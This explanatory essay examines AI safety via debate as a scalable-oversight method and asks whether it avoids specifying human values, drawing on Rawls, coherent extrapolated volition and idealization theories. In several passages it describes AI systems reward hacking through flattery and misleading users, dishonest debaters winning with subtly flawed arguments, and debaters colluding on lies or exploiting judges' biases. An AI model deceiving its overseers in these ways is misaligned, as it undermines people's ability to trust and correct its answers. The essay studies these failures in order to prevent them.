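# Does AI safety via debate avoid having to specify human values?

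## What is AI safety via debate, and what is a procedural target?

AI safety via debate is a proposal for training AI systems to give honest and useful answers to questions that people cannot settle unaided. Two AI systems argue over a question, a human judge decides which made the better case, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then all at OpenAI, introduced the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018). The proposal is part of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people want.

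Much of alignment is difficult because nobody can write down what people want. Debate seems to offer a way around this. Its designers write rules for an argument and choose someone to judge it, and the rules don't specify which outcomes are good. One could therefore defend debate by arguing that designers need a fair procedure and a reasonable judge, and can leave human values unspecified. No proponent states this defence in full, so it has to be pieced together from what several of them wrote. Whether it holds depends a good deal on the details of the debate game.

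### Why people need help with checking

Irving and colleagues start with tasks that a person can demonstrate, such as labelling an image or picking up a block with a robotic gripper. An AI system can learn these by imitation. Other tasks are too hard for a person to do, but the person can still recognise when they are done well. For example, few people could control a robot's joints to make it do a backflip, but anyone can watch two attempts and say which came closer. Developers train AI systems on such tasks with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the system attempts the task, people rate the results, and training makes the well-rated behaviour more common.

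In the hard cases, people cannot judge a result by looking at it. When AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, proposes a move in Go, only a player of roughly its own strength can tell whether the move is good. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a messier case, in which an AI agent carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The agent might compute hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and write up the most surprising one. That is bad science, but the paper could look sound, and even an expert would struggle to judge the full output directly.

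Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, attribute some of the difficulty to people's biased snap judgments, missing knowledge and limits on how much they can work out in the time available. Deciding whether a particular injury amounts to malpractice, for example, requires knowledge of both medicine and law, and some questions need more kinds of expertise than any one person has.

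Rating such work by eye is unreliable, and training a system on those ratings makes the problem worse, because the system learns whatever the judge rewards, including by mistake. Researchers call exploiting these mistakes reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) lists flattery, bragging and misleading the user among the behaviours that tend to earn high ratings by mistake. The wider problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors is called scalable oversight.

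One remedy is to train a second system to point out flaws in the first system's answer. But the alleged flaws may be spurious, and the person may be no better at judging the criticism than at judging the answer. The criticism therefore needs its own criticism, which needs criticism in turn. Irving, Christiano and Amodei arrive at debate by letting this exchange continue until the person has heard enough to decide.

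### The 2018 game

The simplest version goes as follows.

1. Both AI systems, by custom Alice and Bob, receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. Each system trains to maximise its own probability of winning. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

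Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on holiday, assuming that the judge can compare destinations once someone has named them. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bob is ahead because Bali sounds warmer. Alice takes the lead by pointing out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob regains it by replying that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side can't think of anything else that would change the judge's mind, and resigns.

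Feeling certain is not a reason for the judge to end the debate. A judge who stopped after the opening answers would have picked Bali without considering the passport, and one who stopped a move later would have picked Alaska without knowing about the expedited passport service.

The game differs from a school debate or a lawsuit in several ways. Nobody assigns sides, so neither system has to defend something it takes to be false. A debater needs to refute only one of its opponent's points, whereas competitive debaters lose marks for every point they leave unanswered. A debater who changes position loses. If Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali, and Alice then switches to Hawaii, Bob should win, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska. *AI safety via debate* (2018) concedes that this would be an odd way for people to talk, because people learn from each other as they argue, but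 it is concerned with the end of training, when each side already opens with the best answer it has. A debater may also plead ignorance, but it then has to win the argument that the question is too hard, because otherwise the plea would work on every question and the debates would be useless.

All of this happens during training. To save human time, a separate model can learn to predict the judge's verdicts and decide most of the debates. After training, a user can ask a question and read the opening answer without a debate. The verdicts affect that answer indirectly, because training on them made some answers more likely than others.

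### What the judge should reward

The judge needs an instruction, and Irving and colleagues suggest this one: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

Truth and usefulness are separate demands. The claim that Alaska is larger than Bali is true but doesn't help anyone choose a holiday, while the claim that a certain Balinese beach is always empty would be very useful if it were true. The judge can look up how long an expedited passport takes, but how much a two-week wait matters depends on when the traveller wants to leave and what a delay would spoil. The instruction leaves open to whom and for what a statement should be useful, so the judge has to decide.

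Irving and Askell retell the example with a second line of argument that makes this easier to see. One debater objects that Bali is too hot, and the other replies that the traveller would rather be too hot than too cold. The first then says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and the second points out that it is January. The verdict depends both on facts about the climate and the date and on the traveller's preference for heat over cold. Irving and Askell also stipulate that their imaginary travel assistant knows about people's values, so the preference comes from outside the rules of the debate. A sample question in the 2018 paper also mixes facts and values, with more at stake. It asks whether to interview Eve, given her résumé. A debate can bring out what Eve has done, but someone still has to decide what makes a candidate worth an interview.

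### Why honesty is supposed to win

Debate is useful only if honest play beats dishonest play. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

The idea is that a liar has to make a false statement fit the surrounding facts, which a true statement already does. "AI safety via debate" illustrates this with a photograph that both debaters can see and the judge cannot. Alice says truthfully that it shows a cat, and she marks a small rectangle that she says is centred on the cat's green eye. Bob has claimed that the photograph shows a dog and cannot admit that the green is an eye, so he says that the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of it. Alice answers that grass would leave some green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Every lie Bob adds gives Alice another claim to check against the photograph, and eventually she can reveal a single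 pixel that he cannot explain.

"AI safety via debate" (2018) calls the claim an empirical one, to be tested in each setting, and it has failed in at least one. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving described experiments that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI, in which human debaters argued about physics problems. A liar could win with a long argument in many parts that was false somewhere, because the honest debater could not find the flaw. I take this to be a real counterexample to the general claim, and theorists have since looked for rules that block the tactic on at least some classes of question.

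Even where the claim is true, it is about best play, which training has to find. Irving, Christiano and Amodei hope that in every Nash equilibrium of the game, where neither debater can do better by changing strategy alone, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hope that self-play, in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself, gets close to such an equilibrium and stays there. Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving co-founded in 2026, says in its founding post that safe equilibria are worthless if practical training cannot reach them.

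### How one argument can stand in for thousands

A debate about holidays could turn to beaches, flight times or hotel prices, and the possible debates form a tree. The opening answers are at the root, each branch is a possible reply, and at the tip of each branch is a finished debate with a verdict. The full reason why one answer is better is spread over the whole tree, because an answer is right only if its defender has a good reply to every objection and to every response that follows. With ten possible statements at each of six turns, there would be a million finished debates, and the judge reads only one of them.

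One line of argument can be enough because each debater chooses the branch that they expect to serve them best at every turn. Suppose Alice attacks Bali over the passport and loses. If the heat had been a better line of attack, a strong Alice would have taken it. Her defeat is therefore evidence that the heat would have failed too, so the judge learns something about arguments that nobody made. Irving and colleagues compare this with Go, where an amateur who cannot evaluate a single move by either of two professionals can still watch one game and conclude that the winner is probably the stronger player.

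The inference depends on the debaters' skill. A debater who cannot foresee which lines of argument would win picks poor ones, and its defeat then shows little about the rest of the tree. Irving and Askell accept this, and add that with evenly matched debaters one can at least hope that misleading play still loses. Current models are some way from having the skill the inference requires. Irving told 80,000 Hours that their accuracy decays after a couple of turns of adversarial back-and-forth, whereas people can keep a debate going for hours.

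The comparison with Go is also imperfect. Counting the score correctly in Go always identifies the winner, because the rules determine who won, but a human judge can follow every instruction in a debate and still side with the debater who was wrong.

### Debate in late 2026

Debate remains an active research programme. Li and colleagues published a protocol with stronger guarantees in October 2026. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reported gains for human judges and mixed results for AI judges. Resolution, which counts debate among several research bets, has announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model by debate on mathematics problems and found less reward hacking than in ordinary training against an AI judge, as long as they capped the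 length of the critic's statements. In the interview, Irving guessed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use some version of scalable oversight, together with character training and monitoring, which leaves open how much they will use debate.

### Procedural targets and substantive values

Substantive values are direct claims about which outcomes or actions are good or bad, such as that suffering is bad, that an assistant should not deceive its user, or that a holiday ought to be warm. A developer who trains a system on such claims has to write them down or at least adopt a document that contains them. AI companies already do some of this. Irving told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic trains its models' character with something like virtue ethics, general explanation and a few hard rules, while OpenAI relies on many more rules.

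A procedural target specifies a process to follow and leaves the outcome open. "Recommend somewhere warm" is a substantive instruction, while "Recommend the place that would win a debate judged by this traveller" is a procedural one. The developer who gives the procedural instruction doesn't need an opinion about which destination is best and can't say in advance where the traveller will go. Electoral law similarly sets out how officials count votes without naming a winner.

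A procedural target does not list good results, but it still contains values. For example, Irving, Christiano and Amodei recommend that the judge punish misleading statements, a rule that reflects a view about how arguers ought to behave.

### Rawls's three kinds of procedure

Whether a developer can safely leave the result open depends on what makes a result right. The American philosopher John Rawls drew the relevant distinctions in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), while discussing how to divide benefits and burdens fairly.

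Rawls's example of a perfect procedure is dividing a cake. One person cuts the cake and takes the last piece. The others will take any larger pieces first, so a selfish cutter does best by cutting equally. If we assume that equal shares are fair, the standard of fairness is independent of the procedure, and the procedure is sure to meet it. Rawls thought such cases were rare, if not impossible, where much of practical interest is at stake. The cake still illustrates what the designers of debate want, a game in which a debater that cares only about winning does best by being honest.

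A criminal trial is an imperfect procedure. The court should convict the defendant if and only if the defendant committed the crime, so the right result is again independent of the proceedings. But nobody knows how to design rules of evidence and argument that always produce that result. A court can convict an innocent person even when everyone involved carefully follows the law.

Rawls's example of a pure procedure is gambling. If people freely enter a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, any resulting distribution of money is fair because it came from those bets. There is no independent standard for judging that the wrong person won. Rawls adds that the players must actually place the bets. Nobody may impose a distribution on them just because fair gambling could have produced it.

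On a factual question, debate is like the trial. How long an expedited passport takes is a matter of fact, and a debate that gets it wrong has failed even if everyone followed the rules. Irving and colleagues also compare debate to a courtroom, where experts explain details to judges and juries who lack their knowledge. In Rawls's terms, debate here is an imperfect procedure, and the central claim is a reason to expect that it will seldom err.

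Value-laden questions, whose answers depend on what is good or right as well as on facts, are harder to classify. Irving and Askell lean towards comparing them to a trial, because they believe a right answer exists even where people cannot give it. They identify that answer with the one a person would give with all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think and help in avoiding bias. Philosophers call that state reflective equilibrium, and Irving and Askell admit that it may not be well defined for actual humans. If it is not, and nothing else supplies an independent standard, then a verdict about Eve's interview could be right only in the way that a gambler's winnings are fair, and would depend entirely on the rules and the choice of judge. Rawls's condition that the procedure must actually be carried out would then cause trouble as well, because a system trained by debate gives its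 users opening answers to questions that nobody has debated.

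## Why do proponents say that debate needs no list of values?

If there is a right answer about whether to interview Eve, one obvious plan is to write down what makes it right and train AI systems to follow that. The people who proposed debate think this plan cannot work, and their reasons supply most of the case for leaving values unspecified. Pieced together from several texts, the argument goes like this:

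1. Human values are too complex for simple rules, and too entangled with facts for anyone to separate the two cleanly. Irving and Askell start from this premise.
2. People can still judge particular cases. Irving and Askell say only that "perhaps" they can.
3. People judge a case better once they have heard the arguments about it. Irving and Askell suggest that "Do you prefer A or B in light of argument S?" may get more accurate answers than the bare question.
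4. Developers can therefore train AI systems on people's verdicts about arguments, as Irving and colleagues set out to do with the 2018 game.
5. The designers then need only a fair procedure and a reasonable judge, because the judge brings the values.

No proponent states the last step explicitly. Irving and colleagues come closest in the blog post that announced debate. They hope the game can reward good arguments even though nobody has a predefined test for telling good arguments from bad ones.

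Most of this reasoning supports RLHF equally well, since its raters also judge cases without anyone writing down their values. The case for preferring debate therefore depends heavily on the claim that hearing arguments improves people's judgment.

### Why not write the values down?

Irving and Askell use "human values" to mean people's full set of detailed preferences. General goals such as happiness or loyalty are easy enough to write down but hard for a system to apply.

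In a 2018 talk in London, Askell used the principle "do not harm someone needlessly" as an example. Pushing someone over while shaking their hand violates it, but pushing them to the ground because a car is about to hit them does not. People can easily tell these cases apart, but a programmer who wanted to state the principle for a machine would have to specify what counts as harm and when it is justified, for every situation the machine might encounter. Engineers face an easier version of this problem with self-driving cars. They can't just write "stop at stop signs", because the car first has to learn from examples what a stop sign looks like.

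Values also depend on facts in ways that rules tend to hide. Irving and Askell give the example of a rule that refers to gender, which a system can follow only if it recognises gender accurately. They cite tests in which several commercial classifiers misclassified 1% of white men and up to 34% of black women. Even if everyone agreed on the rule's wording, the system would still apply it wrongly to the women it misclassified.

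These examples make a good case that nobody can write values down with the precision a machine needs, but they don't show that debate avoids moral controversy. Askell stresses that the difficulty arises even where people agree, as nearly everyone would about her handshake case. Debate might save its designers the work of spelling values out, but they could still face every existing disagreement about which values are right.

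The instruction to reward "the most useful true thing" is about as vague as Askell's principle. It is workable only because the designers expect the judge to know what "useful" means.

However, most of the verdicts would come from a model of the judge. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving worried that if this model has to reach human level before it can judge well, developers must align it before they can use it to align the debaters. He hoped that judging would require less than human-level ability, because checking whether one statement is consistent with the next takes less skill than producing a long chain of reasoning, but he called the question unresolved.

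### Judging cases, with and without arguments

Askell says that people can't tell an AI assistant everything they want, but they can tell it that they would rather it saved them 20 minutes than 10. Irving and Askell propose collecting many such judgments about whether an action or outcome is better or worse, and training a system on them. The judgments don't have to separate facts from values. For a system that talks, the better statements might include both "rain falls from clouds" and "rain is good for plants". If the training works, the system ends up with the same fuzzy grasp of approximate rules that people have.

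People's verdicts can be unstable. In OpenAI's summary of *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell note that judgments of how wrong an action is can depend on whether the question includes the word "morally", and that some of people's ethical beliefs prove inconsistent on reflection. A system trained on verdicts alone would learn these quirks too.

Askell expects arguments to help partly because a reason applies to more cases than a single verdict does. Once a system has learned that people want only a certain amount of food at a meal, it doesn't need to ask whether someone would prefer an omelette or 1,000 hot dogs. She also imagines two debaters advising her on which bike to buy. One recommends a red road bike because it is easier to ride on the local hills. The other can truthfully say that its blue bike costs $100 less, but she cares far more about the hills than about $100,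 so the second debater has no true argument that would change her mind and should concede. The debate reveals something about her values that nobody had to write down beforehand.

Arguments can also correct mistakes. Irving and Askell discuss an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés to real employers, giving otherwise identical résumés either white-sounding or African American-sounding names. The names significantly changed the chance of a response. In the podcast interview, Irving suggested that a debater could warn the judge about this bias and point to the applicant's education and experience instead. He said his optimism rests on the assumption that a very smart person with a better way of deciding something can explain it.

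That assumption may not hold for values. The argument began from the observation that people often have correct intuitions about values but can't state the rules behind them. If so, some good moral judgments may have no good explanation, and a debate would favour whichever side had more to say. Irving, Christiano and Amodei similarly warn that their theoretical results may not hold if people cannot formalise their criteria for judgment. This is an awkward concession, because people's inability to formalise their values was the reason for using debate.

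Irving and Askell partly answer this by pointing out that debate doesn't require the judge to have consistent values, since a back-and-forth conversation makes sense even with someone who relies on intuition and emotion. That seems right as a description of how people persuade each other, but it doesn't show whether the judge's verdicts are good. Irving and Askell accept that it is "not obvious" that debate works in this messy setting.

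They also accept that arguments can make judgment worse. A judge who is willing to correct a bias will benefit from hearing about it, but one who enjoys having it confirmed will reward debaters for confirming it. Irving and Askell therefore suspect that debate works only for judges above some threshold of ability, which Askell described in a talk as a threshold of "rationality and goodness". They say they don't know whether people are above it. In later online comments, Irving called systematic bias a big issue because it could spoil the answer even if someone worked through every possible branch of the debate.

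### How much are proponents claiming?

Proponents who say that debate needs no list of values still accept that someone has to make value judgments. The judge has to reward usefulness, and Irving and Askell want human data because a system needs it to distinguish good patterns from bad ones. Ideally, they say, the system would learn only facts from books and the internet, and would learn values from the human answers. This is hard to reconcile with their own premise that facts and values can't be cleanly separated.

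One could try to keep values out by restricting debate to questions of fact. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on human-moderated debate between AI systems, sets the goal that whenever people rely on an answer, a human should at some point have fully understood why it is correct. Such debates could establish what Eve did in her last job, but not whether an employer should interview her. Debate researchers have generally wanted help with the second kind of question too. In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe looking for ways to get "correct and helpful answers" from experts, and "helpful" raises the same difficulty as "useful".

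A more modest claim is that the designers need to make no value judgments beyond choosing a judge and writing the rules. This is the procedural defence proper, and the 2018 paper fits it best. Irving and colleagues admit there that they have no definition of honesty. Rewarding both debaters whenever both were honest would require one, and without it the debaters could collude on lies that sounded consistent. They keep the game adversarial instead, so that each debater gains by exposing the other's lies. If honest play does win, the rules reward honesty without the designers having to define it.

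Irving still had this ambition when he told Filan (2022), in *16 - Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, that he wanted a protocol that gives "good answers that we endorse after reflection". He also wanted training to settle as many details of the protocol as possible. For example, designers needn't decide when the judge should speak, because a debater trained to win has a reason to ask what the judge is thinking and clear up any misunderstanding before the verdict. But Irving added that this won't always be possible and that designers will still have many choices to make.

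Some of those choices concern what counts as good reasoning. In an online discussion of the 2018 paper, one reader considered a debater, Alice, whose case rests on many weak pieces of evidence. However careful she is, she will be overconfident about some of them, and Bob can attack the worst one. To defend herself, Alice would have to show that she reasoned as well as she could in the time she had, and the judge would need a notion of correct reasoning to assess that. Irving's reply didn't address this point directly, but he did say that the judge's instructions could include a better understanding of what good debates look like. The exception for "choosing a judge and writing the rules" could therefore grow quite large. Instructions on how to combine weak evidence about quantum computing involve little ethics, but instructions on how to weigh Eve's experience against her potential come close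 to telling the judge what to value.

Irving and Askell raise a further difficulty for the procedural defence when they divide alignment into three subproblems: defining human values satisfactorily, gathering data that fit the definition, and finding machine-learning methods that can learn reliably from the data. They say they are significantly uncertain about all three. Their rough definition is that values are whatever makes people choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection", with differences between groups taken into account. Somebody still has to decide which corrections are suitable and how to handle the differences.

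This doesn't refute the procedural defence, because a definition of values doesn't have to list them. "The tallest person in the room" identifies someone without naming them, and "whatever would win a debate before this judge" could identify an answer in the same way. Irving and Askell say that any alignment scheme is also a proposed definition of what it means to be aligned. Irving made a similar point about debate in the podcast interview, presenting it as a practical stand-in for reflective equilibrium or coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

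The designers still have to decide whether the definition is a good one, which can't be settled by the rules of debate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei acknowledge in their abstract that debate raises "theoretical questions about the meaning of AI alignment", which they leave open. Irving also told the podcast that he would not trust reflective equilibrium if it led to the conclusion that humanity's present values should be locked in immediately. He was willing to reject a result because of its content, so he was relying on at least one value that he hadn't left to the procedure.

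The weakest version of the claim is that debate needs fewer and less contested value judgments from its designers. Irving and Askell's paper supports this version better than the other two. Designers would write instructions for judges instead of an entry for every preference, which leaves them much less to specify. Some of the judgments they rely on are widely shared. In the résumé experiment, for instance, people may disagree about whether to hire an applicant, but most would agree that the answer shouldn't depend on the applicant's name. Where people still disagree, Irving and Askell would have the system choose an action that is reasonable on any of the competing views, or return the question to people to deliberate.

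All this makes the designers' task smaller but still controversial, since people also disagree about which views are reasonable enough to count.

### Does the word "useful" smuggle in ethics?

Lucas Perry, who hosted the Future of Life Institute podcast, raised the problem with Irving in 2019. He first suggested assuming that the human judge is "already value aligned", meaning the judge has the values the AI system should learn. He then pointed out that debaters have to say what is useful as well as what is true, and that the useful part "smuggles in a lot issues with normative things in ethics and metaethics". Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and whether any of them are true.

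Irving replied with the example of asking the debaters what a person, a company or the whole world should do next "in order to optimize total utility". The useful answer is then the right action to take. A good debate about it would have to explain why actions are good, so it would cover ethics, metaethics and strategy, and draw on roughly all of human knowledge. Irving thus agreed that "useful" brings in ethics, and expected the debaters to argue about the ethics openly.

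Irving's example makes this look easier than it is. "Optimize total utility" is close to the instruction a utilitarian would give, and utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, is contested. Someone who thinks you should sometimes keep a promise even when breaking it would do slightly more good would object to the question before the debate began. The wording may be only a slip in conversation, and elsewhere in the interview Irving asks simply "What should we do?" With that wording, the debaters have to argue about the goal as well as the means, which leaves the difficulty to the judge.

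In Eve's case, Alice says that Eve should get the interview because she has the best record of any applicant. Bob says that it should go to someone else, who has achieved nearly as much with far fewer advantages. They agree on all the facts. In the photograph game, Alice could end the argument by revealing a pixel, and in Irving's example of a debate about quantum computing, a debater could expose a false definition by pointing to Wikipedia. Neither Alice nor Bob has similar evidence here, so the judge has to decide how much a person's advantages should count.

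They could argue at a more general level. Alice might claim that employers should reward achievement, and Bob might reply that her principle would favour an applicant whose parents had paid for every opportunity. The judge might learn from this that a seemingly obvious principle has unacceptable consequences. Alice and Bob could then question each other's standards of what is acceptable. When they reach the limit on statements, the judge must still pick a winner, and two judges who understood every step could pick differently because one cares more about achievement. Training would treat either verdict as identifying the most useful true statement in the debate.

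Debate also loses one of the advantages Irving claims for it when it moves to general principles. Later in the same interview, he compared debate with amplification, a related scheme in which a person breaks a hard question into easier ones. Asked where to go on holiday, that person might begin with "What would be a good way to decide where to go on vacation?" and then have to ask what makes a way of deciding good. Debaters can just say "Bali" or "Alaska" and argue from there. Irving thought that people reason more reliably about concrete questions like this, and he acknowledged that a debate about metaethics would have to bring back the abstract reasoning. Questions about metaethics are also where his answer to Perry depends most on the judge.

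A defender of debate can say that none of this is a problem, because the judge was always meant to be the source of the values. This works fairly well as a defence of the designers, since they haven't written an ethical theory and the judge has at least heard the case for each side. But it depends on Perry's suggestion that the judge already has the right values. If the judge doesn't, the debaters will learn to make whichever ethical arguments the judge finds convincing. Askell said that the verdicts should come from "a vetted set of people" and not from anonymous internet users, so whoever does the vetting has a say in which ethical arguments win.

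## Does debate inherit the problems of indirect normativity?

Indirect normativity is the strategy of specifying how to find the values an AI system should have, instead of specifying the values themselves. Alignment researchers were exploring it long before anyone proposed debate, and moral philosophers have argued for even longer about a similar idea, that what is good for people is whatever they would want after ideal reflection. Debate looks like a practical version of indirect normativity, so the standard objections to that strategy may also apply to debate.

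### Earlier versions

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) set out the best-known version of indirect normativity as an account of "Friendliness", Yudkowsky's name for the objective of a safe and very powerful AI. In one of its simplest examples, a man wants a diamond but asks for the wrong one of two boxes. Anyone who knows where the diamond is should give him the other box, because he would ask for that one if he knew the diamond was in it.

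Coherent extrapolated volition extends this reasoning to all of humanity and corrects for more than missing facts. According to LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and "had grown up farther together". It would repeat the prediction for humanity as a whole and look for desires that converge. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed and to hold back where they conflicted.

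Paul Christiano, later one of debate's inventors, tried to make an idea of this kind mathematically precise in a 2012 blog post, *A Formalization of Indirect Normativity*. Roughly, it works like this:

1. Collect enough data about one person to pick out a mathematical model of how that person would respond to any input.
2. Imagine the modelled person in a simple virtual environment, with a practically unlimited computer and as much time as they need. They can think, run experiments and simulate other people to consult.
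3. Eventually the person writes down a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score. The AI's goal is to maximise that score.

Nobody has to run this process. A capable AI could work out some features of the result without computing it, just as you can tell a huge product is even once you spot an even factor. It could infer, for example, that hardly anyone who had thought for that long would favour human extinction. Christiano later wrote that he didn't consider the proposal an adequate solution to controlling AI, but he did think it was a precise goal that wouldn't be terrible if an AI pursued it literally.

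Nick Bostrom gave the general case for indirect normativity in *Superintelligence* (2014). A superintelligent AI would probably reason better than people about most things, including which values to pursue, so designers who settle the values themselves risk making their own mistakes permanent. Alongside coherent extrapolated volition, he considered telling the AI to do what is morally right and letting it work out what that is. This instruction assumes there is a moral truth to find, whereas coherent extrapolated volition relies only on facts about how people would reflect.

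### Debate as a definition of reflection

Irving himself made the connection with debate. He told the Future of Life Institute that letting a human think for a very long time is "sort of a definition" of the answer developers want, but a strange one, since no human can think for that long. He wanted something that would define long reflection and also work as an algorithm. Amplification was the first candidate and debate the next. He said debate is an attempt to simulate what would happen if you considered all possible arguments, picked out the most important ones and summarised them in an answer.

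If debate is an algorithm for estimating what long reflection would conclude, its estimate can be wrong. This kind of error is impossible if debate defines long reflection, because its outcome is then correct by definition. Irving moves between these two roles. He called whether debate achieves reflective equilibrium a complicated empirical and theoretical question, which makes sense only if reflective equilibrium is something other than the outcome of a debate.

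In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell suggest defining alignment by the answers a person would give at reflective equilibrium, and they present debate as an attempt to approximate those answers. They distinguish actions that humans consider good from actions that are good in some objective, universal sense, even if most people disagree. They take no position on whether objective good exists, but they say it is "not yet available as a target for AI training". They also expect people and cultures to still disagree at reflective equilibrium.

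Some correct answers may also vary between communities. Irving and Askell mention the trust game, in which an investor hands money to a trustee, who decides how much to give back. In one community the right thing might be to return at least half, but the answer might be different in the next town. A researcher could learn what is right in a given community by asking earlier players how much a trustee should return, but not by asking how much most trustees do return. Someone who didn't know what the community expected could get the answer wrong however long they reflected alone.

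*A pluralist perspective on AI Alignment*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, gives an example of how moral reflection might go. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wouldn't push a man in front of it to save five. You might explain the difference with the principle that nobody should use a person merely as a means, then drop the principle when you learn that the aversion to pushing may be an evolved reaction to hands-on violence. Then you learn that the urge to save the greatest number may also have evolved, as a way of getting help in return. The essay recommends debate because two well-informed AI systems could have this argument for you, more rigorously than you could in your head. You would still have to decide which reactions to keep as values and which to dismiss as biases.

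### How the schemes differ

| | Coherent extrapolated volition | Christiano's 2012 version | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose reflection counts | All of humanity's | One person's, perhaps with simulated advisers | The judge's |
| How the AI gets the result | It predicts what people would want | It reasons about a mathematical definition | It learns from verdicts on sample debates |
| What happens when people disagree | The AI holds back | The modelled person decides | It depends on how designers combine judges |
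| When living people can intervene | Perhaps once, with a veto | Before launch | Throughout training, and afterwards if users want to judge |

Debate compares most favorably with indirect normativity on people's ability to intervene. Yudkowsky considered letting someone look at the result of the extrapolation and veto it, but not amend it. Extrapolated humanity would have far more power. He explained in a June 2004 mailing-list message that it could change the process or choose to write something other than a Friendly AI. But the people making that choice would be predicted versions of us.

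In debate, living people judge the training debates and can change the rules when something goes wrong. Irving said that a user of the finished system can accept its opening answer, or have it play 1,000 debates in front of a model of the judge for stronger evidence about which answer is right. The user can also judge some of the debates personally to see why an answer wins. Developers could instead remove people and let the system debate each next action on its own, which would make it an autonomous agent. Debate's advantage over the other schemes therefore depends on how people use it.

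Irving also raised the problem of combining several people's judgments. Developers could let each person reach reflective equilibrium and then hold a vote, but this could be disastrous if they pick the wrong person. They could instead hold one debate and have everyone vote on the winner, but this can produce contradictions even when every voter is consistent.

For example, suppose three judges consider whether Eve has the best record and whether the applicant with the best record should get the interview. The first judge says yes to both. The second agrees that Eve has the best record but doesn't think the best record should decide who gets the interview. The third thinks it should, but believes another applicant has a better record. Two of the three judges accept each premise, but two also reject the conclusion that Eve should get the interview. Irving thought developers would probably need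 some mixture of the two methods, but he didn't know what it would look like.

Less obviously, no debate judge ever considers all the arguments together. Each judge reads only one transcript, whereas in reflective equilibrium one mind weighs everything and makes its judgments fit each other. This makes little difference when the question is whether a passport will arrive in time. But suppose the case for Eve rests on twenty small signs of promise and the debate has room for three. Alice can tell the judge that there are seventeen more, but the judge then has to guess how much they would matter. Someone who reflected for a year might find the twenty signs decisive and so reach a different answer about Eve than the debate did, even though nobody lied.

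Winning one debate also does not make a judge's verdicts consistent across cases. A judge could give more weight to achievement in Eve's case and to disadvantage in the next applicant's, and nobody would object unless a debater knew about the earlier verdict.

### What makes the reflective answer right?

Theories that base what is good on people's attitudes have to allow that people can be wrong about what is good. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) objects to the simplest kind of relativism, on which an action is wrong for you if and only if you disapprove of it. On that view you can't be morally mistaken, so you can't make moral progress and you have no reason to reflect.

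The usual remedy is to look at what people would want under better conditions. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives two examples. A woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that the marriage would fail. Someone who has never tried pineapple may not want it, though they would love the taste. Many philosophers have defended full-information accounts, which hold that what is good for you depends on what you would want if you fully understood your options.

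Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks what justifies this change from what people want to what they would want. He compares it with making sure a watch has a charged battery. The time doesn't depend on the watch, and a charged watch is more likely to show it correctly, so you have a reason to charge it. If the time were whatever your watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong, and you would no longer have that reason.

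The same reasoning creates a dilemma for anyone who defines good answers by reflection. If there is a moral truth that doesn't depend on anyone's reflection, extra information and time are valuable because they help people find it. But someone has to check that they do help, and even careful reflection would be bad if it led away from the truth.

If reflection instead makes its own result right, there is no separate truth for it to miss. But different ways of reflecting may lead to different results, so choosing one of them needs a justification. Without a separate truth, that justification can't be that the chosen way is more accurate.

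### Why the choice of reflection matters

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical mistakes but regularly turns its readers into egoists. If you are an altruist and learn that it would convert you too, should your ideal self have read it? Before reading it you might call it brainwashing, but afterwards you would say it had shown you a better way to live. A standard of "full information" seems to require reading the book, but it doesn't determine which description is correct.

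The order in which people learn things might also matter. Carlsmith suggests that you could end up with different values if you read the same books and had the same experiences in a different order. Using the method of reflection you now prefer may not solve this, because you may be torn between several methods, and your preference could be a mistake. If you instead appeal to the method you would prefer after reflection, you have to say which kind of reflection you mean.

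These problems are especially serious for debate, because debaters look for whatever will change the judge's verdict. A person reflecting alone might never come across the novel, but a debater who knew it would win the debate could quote from it. The other debater could warn the judge, but would have no lie to expose. Carlsmith discusses one possible test, distrusting any method of persuasion that would have worked for any conclusion. This would rule out hypnotising the judge, which could work for either side, but not quoting the novel, which persuades through its content.

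Debate does better against another group of objections to full information. In 1994, Sobel doubted that anyone could be fully acquainted with every life they might lead, partly because some lives are only possible for people who don't know the alternatives. In 1995, Connie Rosati argued that someone changed enough to take in all that information might no longer have any authority over what is good for the original person.

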